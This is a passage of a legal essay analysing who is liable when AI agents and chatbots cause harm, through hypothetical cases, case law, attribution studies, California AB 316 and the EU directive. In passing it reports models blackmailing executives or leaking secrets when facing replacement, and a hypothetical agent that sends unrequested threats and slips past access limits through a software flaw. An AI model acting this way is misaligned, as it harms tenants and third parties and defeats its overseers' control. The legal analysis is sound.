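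The final statement largely addresses this concern. The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm caused by AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted by Pinsent Masons). According to Freshfields, the Taskforce regards autonomous acts as close in substance to human decisions, but is concerned that there may be nobody else to hold legally responsible. The similarity to a human decision would normally help the company avoid liability, but the lack of anyone else to sue is a reason to hold it liable anyway. Someone stabbed with a kitchen knife can at least sue the attacker, but someone harmed by an AI agent can't sue the agent.

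Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) says the result will depend on the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and how closely somebody supervised it or should have. An agent that only drafts letters has little autonomy, and a landlord who approves 200 of its drafts without reading them is plainly at fault. If the agent can send the letters itself, both the developer and the landlord should know that its mistakes will reach tenants before anyone has seen them.

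The exception for unforeseeable acts may be very narrow. In the Law Commission's example, a household robot that has passed every test injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. Its software may have classified the child as rubbish, or calculated that the home would stay cleaner if the child could not make a mess. The Commission observes that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected", and reasons that injury to a child is a foreseeable risk of any machine that moves around the same rooms as the child, however unlikely the injury is and however it happens.

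The robot's makers could still win if they took every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty. It makes sense to argue the case over breach, because the court can then distinguish a company that tested its robot thoroughly from one that did not. A rule that the robot's act breaks the chain of causation would protect both.

Published experiments narrow the exception further. The Commission describes one in which a leading AI developer gave 16 models email access and simple tasks at fictional companies. When faced with replacement or a conflict with their goals, some models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked information to competitors, even after being told not to. A company whose agent threatens someone today can hardly argue that nobody could have imagined such an act.

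### Is an agent like a child?

Mandagere reports that the Taskforce also compares an autonomous AI system with a human child. Children have limited autonomy, and courts do not usually treat their acts, even deliberate and voluntary ones, as breaking the chain of causation. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, for example, the Post Office was still liable despite the boys' meddling.

This comparison separates acting on purpose from making a free and informed choice. The boys in *Hughes* had a goal when they took the lamp, but that did not make their act a free and informed choice. Likewise, the fact that an agent was pursuing some goal when it sent an eviction notice is not enough for its developer to call the notice the agent's own decision.

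The comparison with children explains less well why an agent's act should leave the chain of causation intact. Courts make allowances for children because they are immature, and expect more of them as they grow up. A 17-year-old who deliberately sets fire to a shed may well break the chain where a six-year-old would not. An AI company could argue that its latest agent drafts letters and writes software better than most adults, and so should not be compared to a child. If that argument succeeded, the makers of the most capable systems would have the best defence, which would contradict the Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

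A judge can avoid this result by asking why an adult's choice breaks the chain. The Lords in *Kennedy* were respecting the freedom of informed adults to run their own lives, and such an adult can usually be held responsible for the choice. Neither reason applies to software that has no legal rights or money and cannot be prosecuted. On this reasoning, an agent's act does not break the chain, however skilled the agent is.

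The comparison with parents is also of limited help to claimants. English law holds parents liable for their own carelessness, such as leaving a young child alone with matches, but not for everything their children damage. A person injured by an AI agent's act must likewise show that a developer or deployer was careless. But an AI company has much more control than a parent, since it chose the training data and decided what the agent may do without permission, so a court can reasonably demand more of it.

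Mandagere notes the Taskforce's view that a general-purpose model's output will always be unpredictable to some degree, and that a court may attribute that output to a decision by someone other than the developer. A developer could use this to argue that the tenant should sue the landlord who gave the agent access to a folder of legal notices. The tenant would still have someone to sue, but the landlord may have less money than the developer.

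### Kim's case against machine autonomy

Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, rejects the idea that AI systems are autonomous at all. In Kim's account, training a system means fitting a mathematical function to data under rules that people chose and the system cannot depart from. Given the same input and conditions, including any random numbers it uses, the system produces the same output. Kim calls this automation. On this view, the harm is "AI-mediated" rather than caused by AI, and human control remains, spread among the people who selected the data, designed the model, tested it and deployed it.

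Kim compares such harm with a brick that falls on a pedestrian. The causes may include gravity, bad engineering, someone who dropped the brick on purpose and the pedestrian's choice of route. A court has to decide which human contributions matter, and the law already has methods for doing so when the cause is uncertain. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a landlord's settings led an agent to send a false notice, and a 40 per cent chance that the developer's training data did. The landlord pays everything under the usual all-or-nothing rule, but only 60 per cent under *proportional liability*, which some legal systems use in such cases, with the developer paying the other 40.

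Kim's main worry is that if judges think of a system as an independent actor, they may overlook human carelessness they could have found, and lawmakers may underestimate how much harm people can prevent. This is a fair criticism of how companies talk about agents. A landlord who says "the agent decided to evict her" draws attention away from whoever allowed it to send eviction notices. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce's draft similarly suggested that courts will often regard AI as simply a tool of the people who control it.

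But showing that a system has no will of its own does not defeat the company's argument. A storm follows the laws of physics and has no will either, yet it can break the chain of causation, so a company could accept everything Kim says about the mathematics and still compare its agent's act to freak weather. The better answer is that an agent's act, unlike a storm, comes from the product itself. If a ship sinks because its engine explodes, the engine's manufacturer cannot call the explosion an intervening event.

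Kim's 2023 statement that developers build most machine-learning applications for specific tasks is also out of date. An agent may now read a mailbox, check a rent account and write to a tenant in a single run, and no tester can try every combination of tasks. This makes it harder to say what a careful developer would have discovered, but the agent is still not a person.

Kim places a user's decision whether to follow a medical app's recommendation within the user's "own sphere", where it may reduce the damages. If the system carries out its own predictions, Kim wants developers to build in safeguards that detect abnormal behaviour. The case of the tenant in the false notice is harder to classify. The agent acts by itself, but the injury happens only because a person who never chose to use the agent believes what it wrote.

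### The false notice, link by link

Suppose a landlord with 300 flats gives an AI agent access to the rent account, the tenants' email addresses and a folder of legal notices, and tells it to reduce arrears. One tenant, a woman of 63, has paid her rent, but the payment arrived under her daughter's name. At nine in the evening the agent emails her a notice in the landlord's name, saying that bailiffs will remove her at seven the next morning. Nobody asked the agent to send such a notice. Bailiffs in England would need a court order, but she does not know that, and the advice lines have closed. She starts carrying boxes down to her car, and at midnight she falls on the stairs and breaks her wrist.

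The landlord and the developer may both argue that the agent's act broke the chain of causation. The Taskforce's test is whether acts of this kind were foreseeable. A baseless eviction notice was foreseeable because payments often arrive under the wrong name, and the landlord had told the agent to bring in money, given it the means to threaten people and left nobody to check its work. The defence's best point is that the agent invented the bailiffs, but this only made a foreseeable kind of false threat more frightening, and *Hughes* does not require such details to be foreseen.

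*The tenant's reaction* needs a different test, because she is a person whose choices the law respects. Under the range-of-responses test, hurried packing is to be expected from someone who thinks she will lose her home in ten hours. Her choice was also not informed, because she acted on a false belief. The chain of causation is intact at both points, and there is little reason to reduce her damages.

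Suppose the email is the same but the reaction is different. The tenant is a man of 35. In the morning a solicitor tells him that the notice is worthless, but he drives to the landlord's office anyway and punches the receptionist. The agent's act is exactly as foreseeable as before. But the tenant knows that his home is safe, so the punch is a free, deliberate and informed crime, and it would probably break the chain between the notice and the receptionist's injury.

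The result is less certain if he never speaks to a solicitor and, thinking the bailiffs have come, attacks a delivery driver who knocks at seven. He is mistaken and under pressure from the notice, but an English court might still consider violence too extreme a response to an eviction. An American court applying section 449 of the Second Restatement would ask whether violence was one of the hazards that made it careless to let an agent send such threats unchecked. People do sometimes fight the officers who come to evict them, so a jury could find that it was.

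In the final variation, the midnight fall stays the same but the agent acts differently. The landlord allows the agent only to draft letters and gives it no access to email. The agent sends the notice anyway, using a flaw in the landlord's software that nobody knew about. The landlord now has a good defence, but mainly because it took sensible care. The developer's position depends on whether it tested how its agents respond to such restrictions. If other agents had already escaped similar limits, the developer could not call the act unforeseeable.

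In these examples, causation depends mostly on the human reaction. The agent's act matters mainly because it shows what the landlord or the developer should have guarded against, which is a question of breach. A court that treated the agent as an intervening actor would have to reject the 63-year-old's claim for a reason unrelated to anything she did.

She would still need evidence of why the agent sent the notice. If the landlord or the developer should have kept a record and did not, she may benefit from a principle described by Mandagere: a court may view a claimant's evidence generously, and the defendant's critically, when the defendant's own breach has made the facts hard to prove. The Taskforce expects courts to consider this principle in AI cases. The notice went out in the landlord's name, which also helps her. Freshfields reports that liability for a false statement is more likely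 when a company presents an AI system as communicating on its behalf. A claim in deceit would probably fail, because it requires somebody to have intended the false statement or been reckless about its truth.

### Who caused the bank theft?

Judges often tell jurors to use common sense about causation, as Lord Justice Rose recommended in *Dear*, and California's substantial-factor instruction relies on the view of a reasonable person. The outcome of a case may therefore depend on how ordinary people see a machine's part in events. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of this question with people in the United Kingdom and the United States. The first had 50 participants and the others about 160 each.

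Every participant read a story about an AI system and a user named Henry Brown, in which somebody hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated both characters from 0 to 100 on how much they caused the losses, how much they were to blame and how well they could foresee the outcome. Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each character's contribution.

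In Study 1, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses hacking on its own. Participants rated the AI higher than Brown for causing the losses (80.4 against 42.2), blame (78.4 against 45) and foresight (67.9 against 38.1). They rated the likelihood of the losses at 16.1 without the AI and 38.3 without Brown.

Study 2 varied how much the AI decided, and Study 3 reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The average ratings for causing the losses were:

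| Story | AI | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank, and it does | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 |
| The AI tells Brown to hack the bank, and he does | 56.3 | 84.4 |
| The AI tells Brown to make money, and he chooses hacking | 27.4 | 92.7 |

When Brown ordered the hacking, participants saw him as the main cause even though the AI carried it out. They rated him much lower as a cause when the AI chose the method. Whether the AI also chose the goal made no significant difference, so a company might gain little with a jury by arguing that its agent was exceptionally independent.

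Study 3 comes closest to the case of a chatbot influencing its user. Participants rated Brown 82 when he gave an explicit instruction to hack, but rated the AI only 56.3 when it gave one. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to ignore an instruction and an AI as largely bound by it. This resembles Glanville Williams's view that a persuader only gives reasons. But Williams would have said that the AI did not cause the theft at all, and participants did not go nearly that far. They also rated the AI 57.3 for blame, against 87.1 for Brown.

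In Study 4 the researchers added the developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to outpace competitors. Brown then ordered the hacking. Participants rated Brown at 85.7 for causing the losses, the developer at 77.9 and the AI at 54.3, and the difference between Brown and the developer was not statistically significant. They thought the developer was the best placed of the three to foresee the outcome.

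In the other version, the developer had not tested the AI properly, and Brown asked only for money and went grocery shopping while it worked. The developer and the AI received similar ratings for causing the losses. Brown's rating was significantly lower than in the matching story without a developer, while the AI's hardly changed.

These results count against a company that tries to blame its own machine. Participants held the AI responsible but did not excuse the developer on that account. However, the developer had done something wrong in both versions, so the study cannot show how people would judge a developer that had tested its system carefully, as the makers of the Law Commission's robot had.

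Study 5 split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. In the story where Brown only asked for money, the tool received a rating of 78.4, the model 68.7 and Brown 25. Brown's rating was about half what he received in the matching story with a single AI, though he had done the same thing in both. A landlord's lawyers would therefore have a reason to describe an agent to the jury as a collection of parts, and the tenant's lawyers would have a reason to describe it as one product that the landlord switched on.

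### From stolen money to self-harm

Carro and Lagnado open their paper with the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, but the stories they use are all about theft. The losses fall on a bank and its customers, who did nothing to cause them. In a suicide, the person who acts is also the person who dies. Some jurors may be reluctant to blame someone who was suffering, and others may feel the decision was that person's alone. A rating of 84.4 for a healthy man who robs a bank is a poor guide to how people would judge a depressed girl of 14, and it is hard to say even whether her rating would be higher or lower.

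Brown's relationship with the AI also differs from those in the lawsuits. He receives one instruction from a "rogue" system raising money for its own political campaign, whereas the families describe months of sympathy and agreement. Readers of the story are told as fact that the exchange triggered the theft. In the suicide suits, the parties dispute whether the conversations triggered the death, and a court cannot use ratings to determine whether a user would have died without them.

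Unlike these participants, a jury hears evidence, receives instructions on the law and decides whether the company's conduct was a substantial factor, rather than rating how causal it was on a scale. An average rating of 56.3 does not show how many participants would have answered yes to that question. A juror who thinks the machine was the main cause still has to decide whether that counts for or against the company, and the judge's instructions could easily settle that.

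The studies are a somewhat better guide to the deluded attack and to versions of the false notice in which the tenant hurts somebody else, because the injured person is an outsider in those cases too. The comparison is still imperfect, because Brown knew that he was robbing a bank, while the deluded user and the frightened tenant act on something false. Researchers could test the false notice with the same method by telling one group that a clerk sent the email and another that an AI agent did, while keeping the midnight fall on the stairs the same. If the landlord's rating dropped in the second version, tenants' lawyers would know that jurors tend to accept the machine's act as an excuse, and could ask the judge for an instruction against it.

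## Ways to adapt the rule, compared

In California, a tenant's lawyer who wanted that instruction could cite a state law that, since January 2026, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's new product liability law, which applies from 9 December 2026, goes further by making causation easier to prove. A growing number of American states have themselves sued OpenAI. Other lawyers would leave judges to develop the law case by case, or would divide responsibility according to how the user and the system worked together. But some of these options hardly affect AI companies' main argument, which is that the user's own act caused the harm.

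### Leaving the law to judges

The simplest option is for legislatures to do nothing while judges apply the existing tests to AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks this would largely work in English law. Judges can also consider details that a short statute cannot cover, such as whether a chatbot's user was a healthy man of 40 or an anxious girl of 14.

The main drawback is delay. More than two years after Garcia sued, courts still have not decided causation in the chatbot suicide suits, and each settlement adds to the delay because it sets no precedent for the next family.

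Judges might also settle on a bad rule. If a user's choice nearly always broke the chain of causation, companies would have little financial reason to protect the users most likely to hurt themselves. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), makes the general point that immunity from liability discourages people from taking care.

Judge Hand's formula can show how large this effect might be. A safeguard is worth having if B < P × L. But a company that considers only money will adopt it if B < q × P × L, where q is the share of the loss that courts make the company pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $4 million a year and would prevent $10 million of expected harm to suicidal users. If courts find a break in the chain for 70 per cent of that loss and award full damages for the rest, q is 0.3. The safeguard then saves the company only $3 million in expected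 damages, so it won't adopt the safeguard.

Defenders of the common law can reply that judges do not have to decide cases this way. If judges treated the chain of causation as unbroken and reduced every award by 30 per cent for the user's share of the blame, the same safeguard would save the company $7 million, enough to cover its cost. The exceptions for youth, illness and false belief also raise q for many vulnerable users, but a company setting its safety budget today has to guess how far those exceptions apply to chatbots.

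### Barring one defence

California's AB 316 addresses the argument that the AI, rather than the defendant, caused the harm. The committee's analysis gives the example of *Moffatt*, in which Air Canada contended that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this, and the committee found no defendant who had succeeded with such a defence.

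The final text is California Civil Code section 1714.46. It covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it applies to both a landlord who uses an AI agent and the agent's developer. Neither may assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. They feared judges would read it as excluding all evidence about the AI system, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) records that senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to address this concern. A defendant may now raise any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present evidence of anyone else's comparative fault.

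The amendment addresses the business groups' concerns but leaves judges with a fine distinction to make. In the false notice case, the landlord cannot argue that the agent, rather than the landlord, threatened the tenant, but can argue that nobody could have expected an agent to send such a threat. A jury could hear the same facts under either argument, so the statute's practical effect may be on the judge's instructions and the lawyers' closing arguments.

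The statute does not bar defences based on a user's own act. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, quotes the bill's author on cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. A company sued over such a death can still argue that the suicide was a superseding cause, because that argument blames a person rather than the AI. A court might have to decide whether the statute applies to deaths before 2026, but even if it does, OpenAI's misuse defence in *Raine* would still be available.

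A critic could therefore say that AB 316 solves a problem that hardly exists. One of the bill's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, anticipated this objection and argued that the public could not wait decades for courts to reject the theory. Carro and Lagnado's studies give this argument some support, because participants often rated the AI as the main cause when it chose the crime.

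The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which backed the bill, said the change would not make any claimant's case easier to prove. The Senate Appropriations Committee thought that removing a defence might improve claimants' chances and encourage more suits. The initiative's view seems right for a chatbot that advises or encourages someone, but the committee's is more plausible for agents, whose makers have more to gain from blaming the machine.

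### Strict liability with easier proof

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) imposes strict liability on manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected that date in May from 9 December. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, so lawyers may well dispute which rules govern a chatbot released in 2025 and heavily updated in 2027.

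Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and the needs of its intended users, so a companion chatbot aimed at teenagers has to be safe enough for teenagers. The directive covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health", as well as damage to property and data. It would not help the man whose agent bought a sponsorship in Davos, because he lost only money.

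Under Article 10, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But courts must presume some of these things in certain situations:

- If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has required, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect", the court presumes the causal link.
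- If the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the link, "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", and shows that it is likely, the court presumes it.

The company can rebut each presumption. In the wrong-dose example, suppose a fault makes the chatbot overstate doses, and the user suffers an injury typical of an overdose. The court would presume that the fault caused the injury, and the company would have to produce evidence against this, such as a log showing that the user took the tablets before asking.

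The case of the encouraged suicide is harder. Research on chatbots and suicide is still thin, so the company would deny that the death was typical of the defect, and the family would have to rely on the third presumption. The company could reply that the difficulty of proof lies in the user's mind, not in the technology, although psychiatry is a science and the words "in particular" leave room for other kinds of difficulty. Even if the presumption applied, messages showing that the user had already decided on suicide before first talking to the chatbot might rebut it.

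The EU's highest court had already moved in this direction. In a 2017 vaccine case described in Mondaq's *Defective by design*, it ruled that national courts may infer causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence even without scientific consensus. In a 2015 case about pacemakers, it held that a device could count as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof of a fault in that particular device. By analogy, a claimant might rely on tests showing that a model confirms delusions far more often than other models.

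Under Article 13, the company's liability is "not reduced or disallowed" if a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, but a court may reduce or disallow it if the injured person was partly at fault. The rule on third parties greatly favours the neighbour in the deluded attack. Under the figures used earlier, a company that was 20 per cent to blame for the neighbour's $1 million loss would pay $520,000 in California. Under the directive it would pay the full amount and could then try to recover some of it from the attacker under national law.

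The company could still argue that the defect did not legally cause the damage. Article 13 applies only if it did, and a national court might decide that a deliberate attack breaks the chain of causation. The US Supreme Court reasoned much like this in the *Exxon Houston* case. But this reading would leave the word "disallowed" with almost no effect, because a third party's act usually defeats a claim by breaking the chain. The neighbour has the stronger argument, though no court has decided the question yet.

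For suicide and self-injury, by contrast, the directive leaves most of the old questions to national judges, who must decide whether a suicidal person was at fault and, if so, whether that was enough to defeat the claim. Lord Bingham, who saw no fault in *Corr*, would presumably not have reduced the damages. Lord Hobhouse, who dissented in *Reeves*, might have disallowed the claim.

Strict liability has an economic argument in its favour as well as making proof easier. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, set out the argument for placing the loss on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. That is often the provider, because users may be unable to recognise or repair a defect in an AI agent. Gabison and Xian add that providers fear risks they cannot quantify, since they do not know how customers will use their systems. They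 suggest that once the law is clear about who is liable, providers and users can share the risk by contract. That could work between a developer and a landlord, but the tenant signs no contract with the developer, and the directive does not let a company limit its liability to an injured person by contract.

A company that fears such risks might refuse useful conversations. Suppose people have a million conversations a year about despair with a chatbot. Each earns the company 2 cents and gives the user a dollar's worth of help, but even a well-designed chatbot does 10 cents' worth of harm per conversation on average. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $80,000 a year on these conversations and would do better to end them, although they do far more good than harm. The California Supreme Court had a similar fear in *Nally*, the case about church counsellors.

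The directive does not go that far, because a company pays only for harm that a defect causes, and a well-designed chatbot is not necessarily defective just because some conversations end badly. A product sold as emotional support may also be unsafe if it refuses to talk to a user in crisis. A company can often prevent the dangerous part of a conversation without ending it, by having the chatbot decline to affirm a wish to die but let the user keep talking. The fear is still reasonable where a company with a safe product cannot easily rebut a presumption. Nobody seems to have measured how many useful conversations liability would discourage.

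A company is also not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect when it released the product or while it still controlled it. This resembles the result in *Doughty*. Member states may remove this defence for certain categories of product, so a company could be liable for an undiscoverable defect in one country but not in another.

The United States has no federal equivalent. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, another Senate bill that autumn would ban AI companions for minors. A ban would prevent some harm but would not settle who pays when an adult is injured. Congress does not appear to have enacted either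 bill.

### Sorting harms by who planned what

Yao, whose paper opened with the Davos agent, proposes that courts start with the log of the interaction. In *pure tool use*, the user controls each step, as with a calculator, and ordinary product law applies. In *collaborative planning*, either the user sets a goal and the AI chooses the means, or the AI recommends something and the user carries it out. In *autonomous drift*, the system pursues an aim the user never gave it.

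Courts would classify the step that did the harm by asking four questions, illustrated here with the false notice. Did a person set a goal? The landlord told the agent to reduce arrears. Does the log connect that goal to the harmful step? Threatening a tenant is a way of collecting rent. Did the agent have permission to take the step? It had access to email and legal notices. Did it do something irreversible, legally consequential or likely to affect outsiders without asking for confirmation? Yes, it acted without asking.

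The notice therefore falls under collaborative planning, and Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. People who hire a contractor are generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods. Since the agent cannot pay, most of the liability would fall on whoever built or deployed it without a confirmation step. A landlord who knowingly let the agent act without restrictions could still be partly liable.

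The wrong-dose case also counts as collaborative planning, but there the person follows the AI. Yao compares this person to a professional who takes a consultant's advice and has a duty to question it. If the system presents a doubtful answer as certain, the developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If the system clearly shows its uncertainty and the professional ignores it, the professional bears more of the blame. Yao developed this comparison for lawyers who cited fictitious cases generated by ChatGPT in their court filings. It fits a nurse better than a patient, who lacks the professional training to question a dose.

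In Yao's example of drift, which draws on the *Garcia* suit, a companion chatbot gradually begins to encourage self-harm, though the user never asked it to. In employment law, an employer is not liable when an employee abandons the job to do something of their own, which lawyers call a *frolic*. Yao treats the chatbot's behaviour as a frolic for which the user is not responsible, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a design that allowed it.

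This explains who should answer for the messages, but not who caused the death. The user's own act still comes between the messages and the death, and Yao does not show why that act doesn't break the chain of causation. The classification also depends on who raised the subject. In the encouraged suicide, the user mentions the wish to die first, so the company could argue that the chatbot was following the user's goal, which would leave the people in the greatest distress with the weakest claims.

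Yao's rule about classifying each step separately offers a partial answer. A user who mentions a wish to die has not thereby asked the chatbot to discourage a conversation with a parent, and a court could treat that reply as drift. The framework may be most useful for deciding breach. Its proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would require developers to:

- ask for confirmation before high-risk actions;
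- show how uncertain a recommendation is;
- check, in long or sensitive interactions, that the system is still pursuing the user's aims;
- keep logs that nobody can alter undetected.

A jury can more easily check whether these features existed than judge a model's training. The company usually controls the logs, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company that kept poor ones. Nobody has tested the standard on real cases. Yao also accepts that users may get so used to confirmation requests that they approve them without thinking.

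### Suits by the states

A state can sue a company without waiting for an injured user to sue. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that they all allege OpenAI unfairly and deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states cite, among other things, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

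A deception claim generally depends on whether what the company told the public was misleading. Messages like those in *Raine* could help a state show that ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI had claimed. The state would not have to prove what caused the death in that case, because a false assurance can mislead parents whether or not their child comes to harm.

The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Florida, which sued in June, seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, as OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* reports. The maximum total would depend on how a court counted violations, and wouldn't measure how much harm ChatGPT did. It would be $10 million if the court counted a thousand misleading advertisements, or $10 billion if it counted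 a million misled users.

Causation can still become an issue in these suits. Florida also asks for damages, and EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the state wants the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care and created a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. To win damages, a state normally has to connect the company's conduct with a loss. A nuisance claim also requires a link between the conduct and some harm to the public, though not necessarily one person's death.

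In California's suit of November 2026, no human act intervenes between OpenAI's conduct and the harm. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, by hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. AB 316 encourages this approach, which focuses on the company's decisions instead of the agents' independence.

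Victims gain little directly from such suits, since civil penalties go to the state. A company might also respond to a deception claim by promising less instead of building a safer product. Court-ordered safeguards best address the second problem. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that in August Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement covering claims by nearly every state. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Public suits do not stop families from bringing their own, but private law must still determine who pays each family.

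### The five cases under each rule

The table shows who would probably bear the loss under each private-law option. It has no column for public enforcement, because a penalty paid to a state does not compensate the victim.

It assumes that the system's output was a factual cause of the injury and that the company was careless or the product defective. The users are the 70-year-old woman who fell on the stairs, the patient who took six tablets without checking the packet, an adult who was already suicidal, the woman who heard tapping, and the 63-year-old tenant who fell while packing.

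| Case | Common law | With AB 316 | EU directive | Yao's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Company | No change | Company | Company, under ordinary product law |
| Wrong dose | Company, with perhaps 30% off for the user's fault | No change | Company, with a reduction for the user's fault | Uncertain: depends partly on how clearly the chatbot showed its doubts |
| Encouraged suicide | Uncertain: probably the family, unless an exception applies | No change | Uncertain: the user's fault may reduce or defeat the claim | Uncertain: the developer if the chatbot drifted, but the user's act remains a problem |
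| Deluded attack | Uncertain: the company if such attacks were a known danger, otherwise the neighbour | No change | Probably the company, in full | Uncertain: the framework mainly divides blame between user and developer |
| False notice | Landlord, developer or both, depending on fault | The same, but neither can blame the agent's autonomy | Developer | Mainly the developer, with a share for a landlord who left the agent unchecked |

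The options differ most in the case of the deluded attack. A neighbour in an EU country would probably recover everything from the company, while a neighbour in England might recover nothing from it because the attack was deliberate. This difference comes almost entirely from Article 13, because AB 316 does not address the attacker's choice and Yao's framework was not designed mainly for injured outsiders.

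In the false notice example, the directive helps the tenant claim against the developer but not against the landlord, who used the agent but did not make it. She would have to rely on ordinary national law to recover from him. If the agent worked as designed and the landlord had switched off its confirmation step, the agent might not be defective, and the landlord would be her only realistic defendant.

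The outcome in the encouraged suicide case stays uncertain under every option because none of them settles when an adult's decision to die is free. If the user were a girl of 14, her family's position would improve under all four, since a court would be slow to find her at fault or to treat her choice as free and informed. Factual cause, which is assumed in the table, would still be an issue. The EU directive would help the family with it, because the company might have to disclose its records and rebut a presumption, whereas a family in California would have to prove the causal link.
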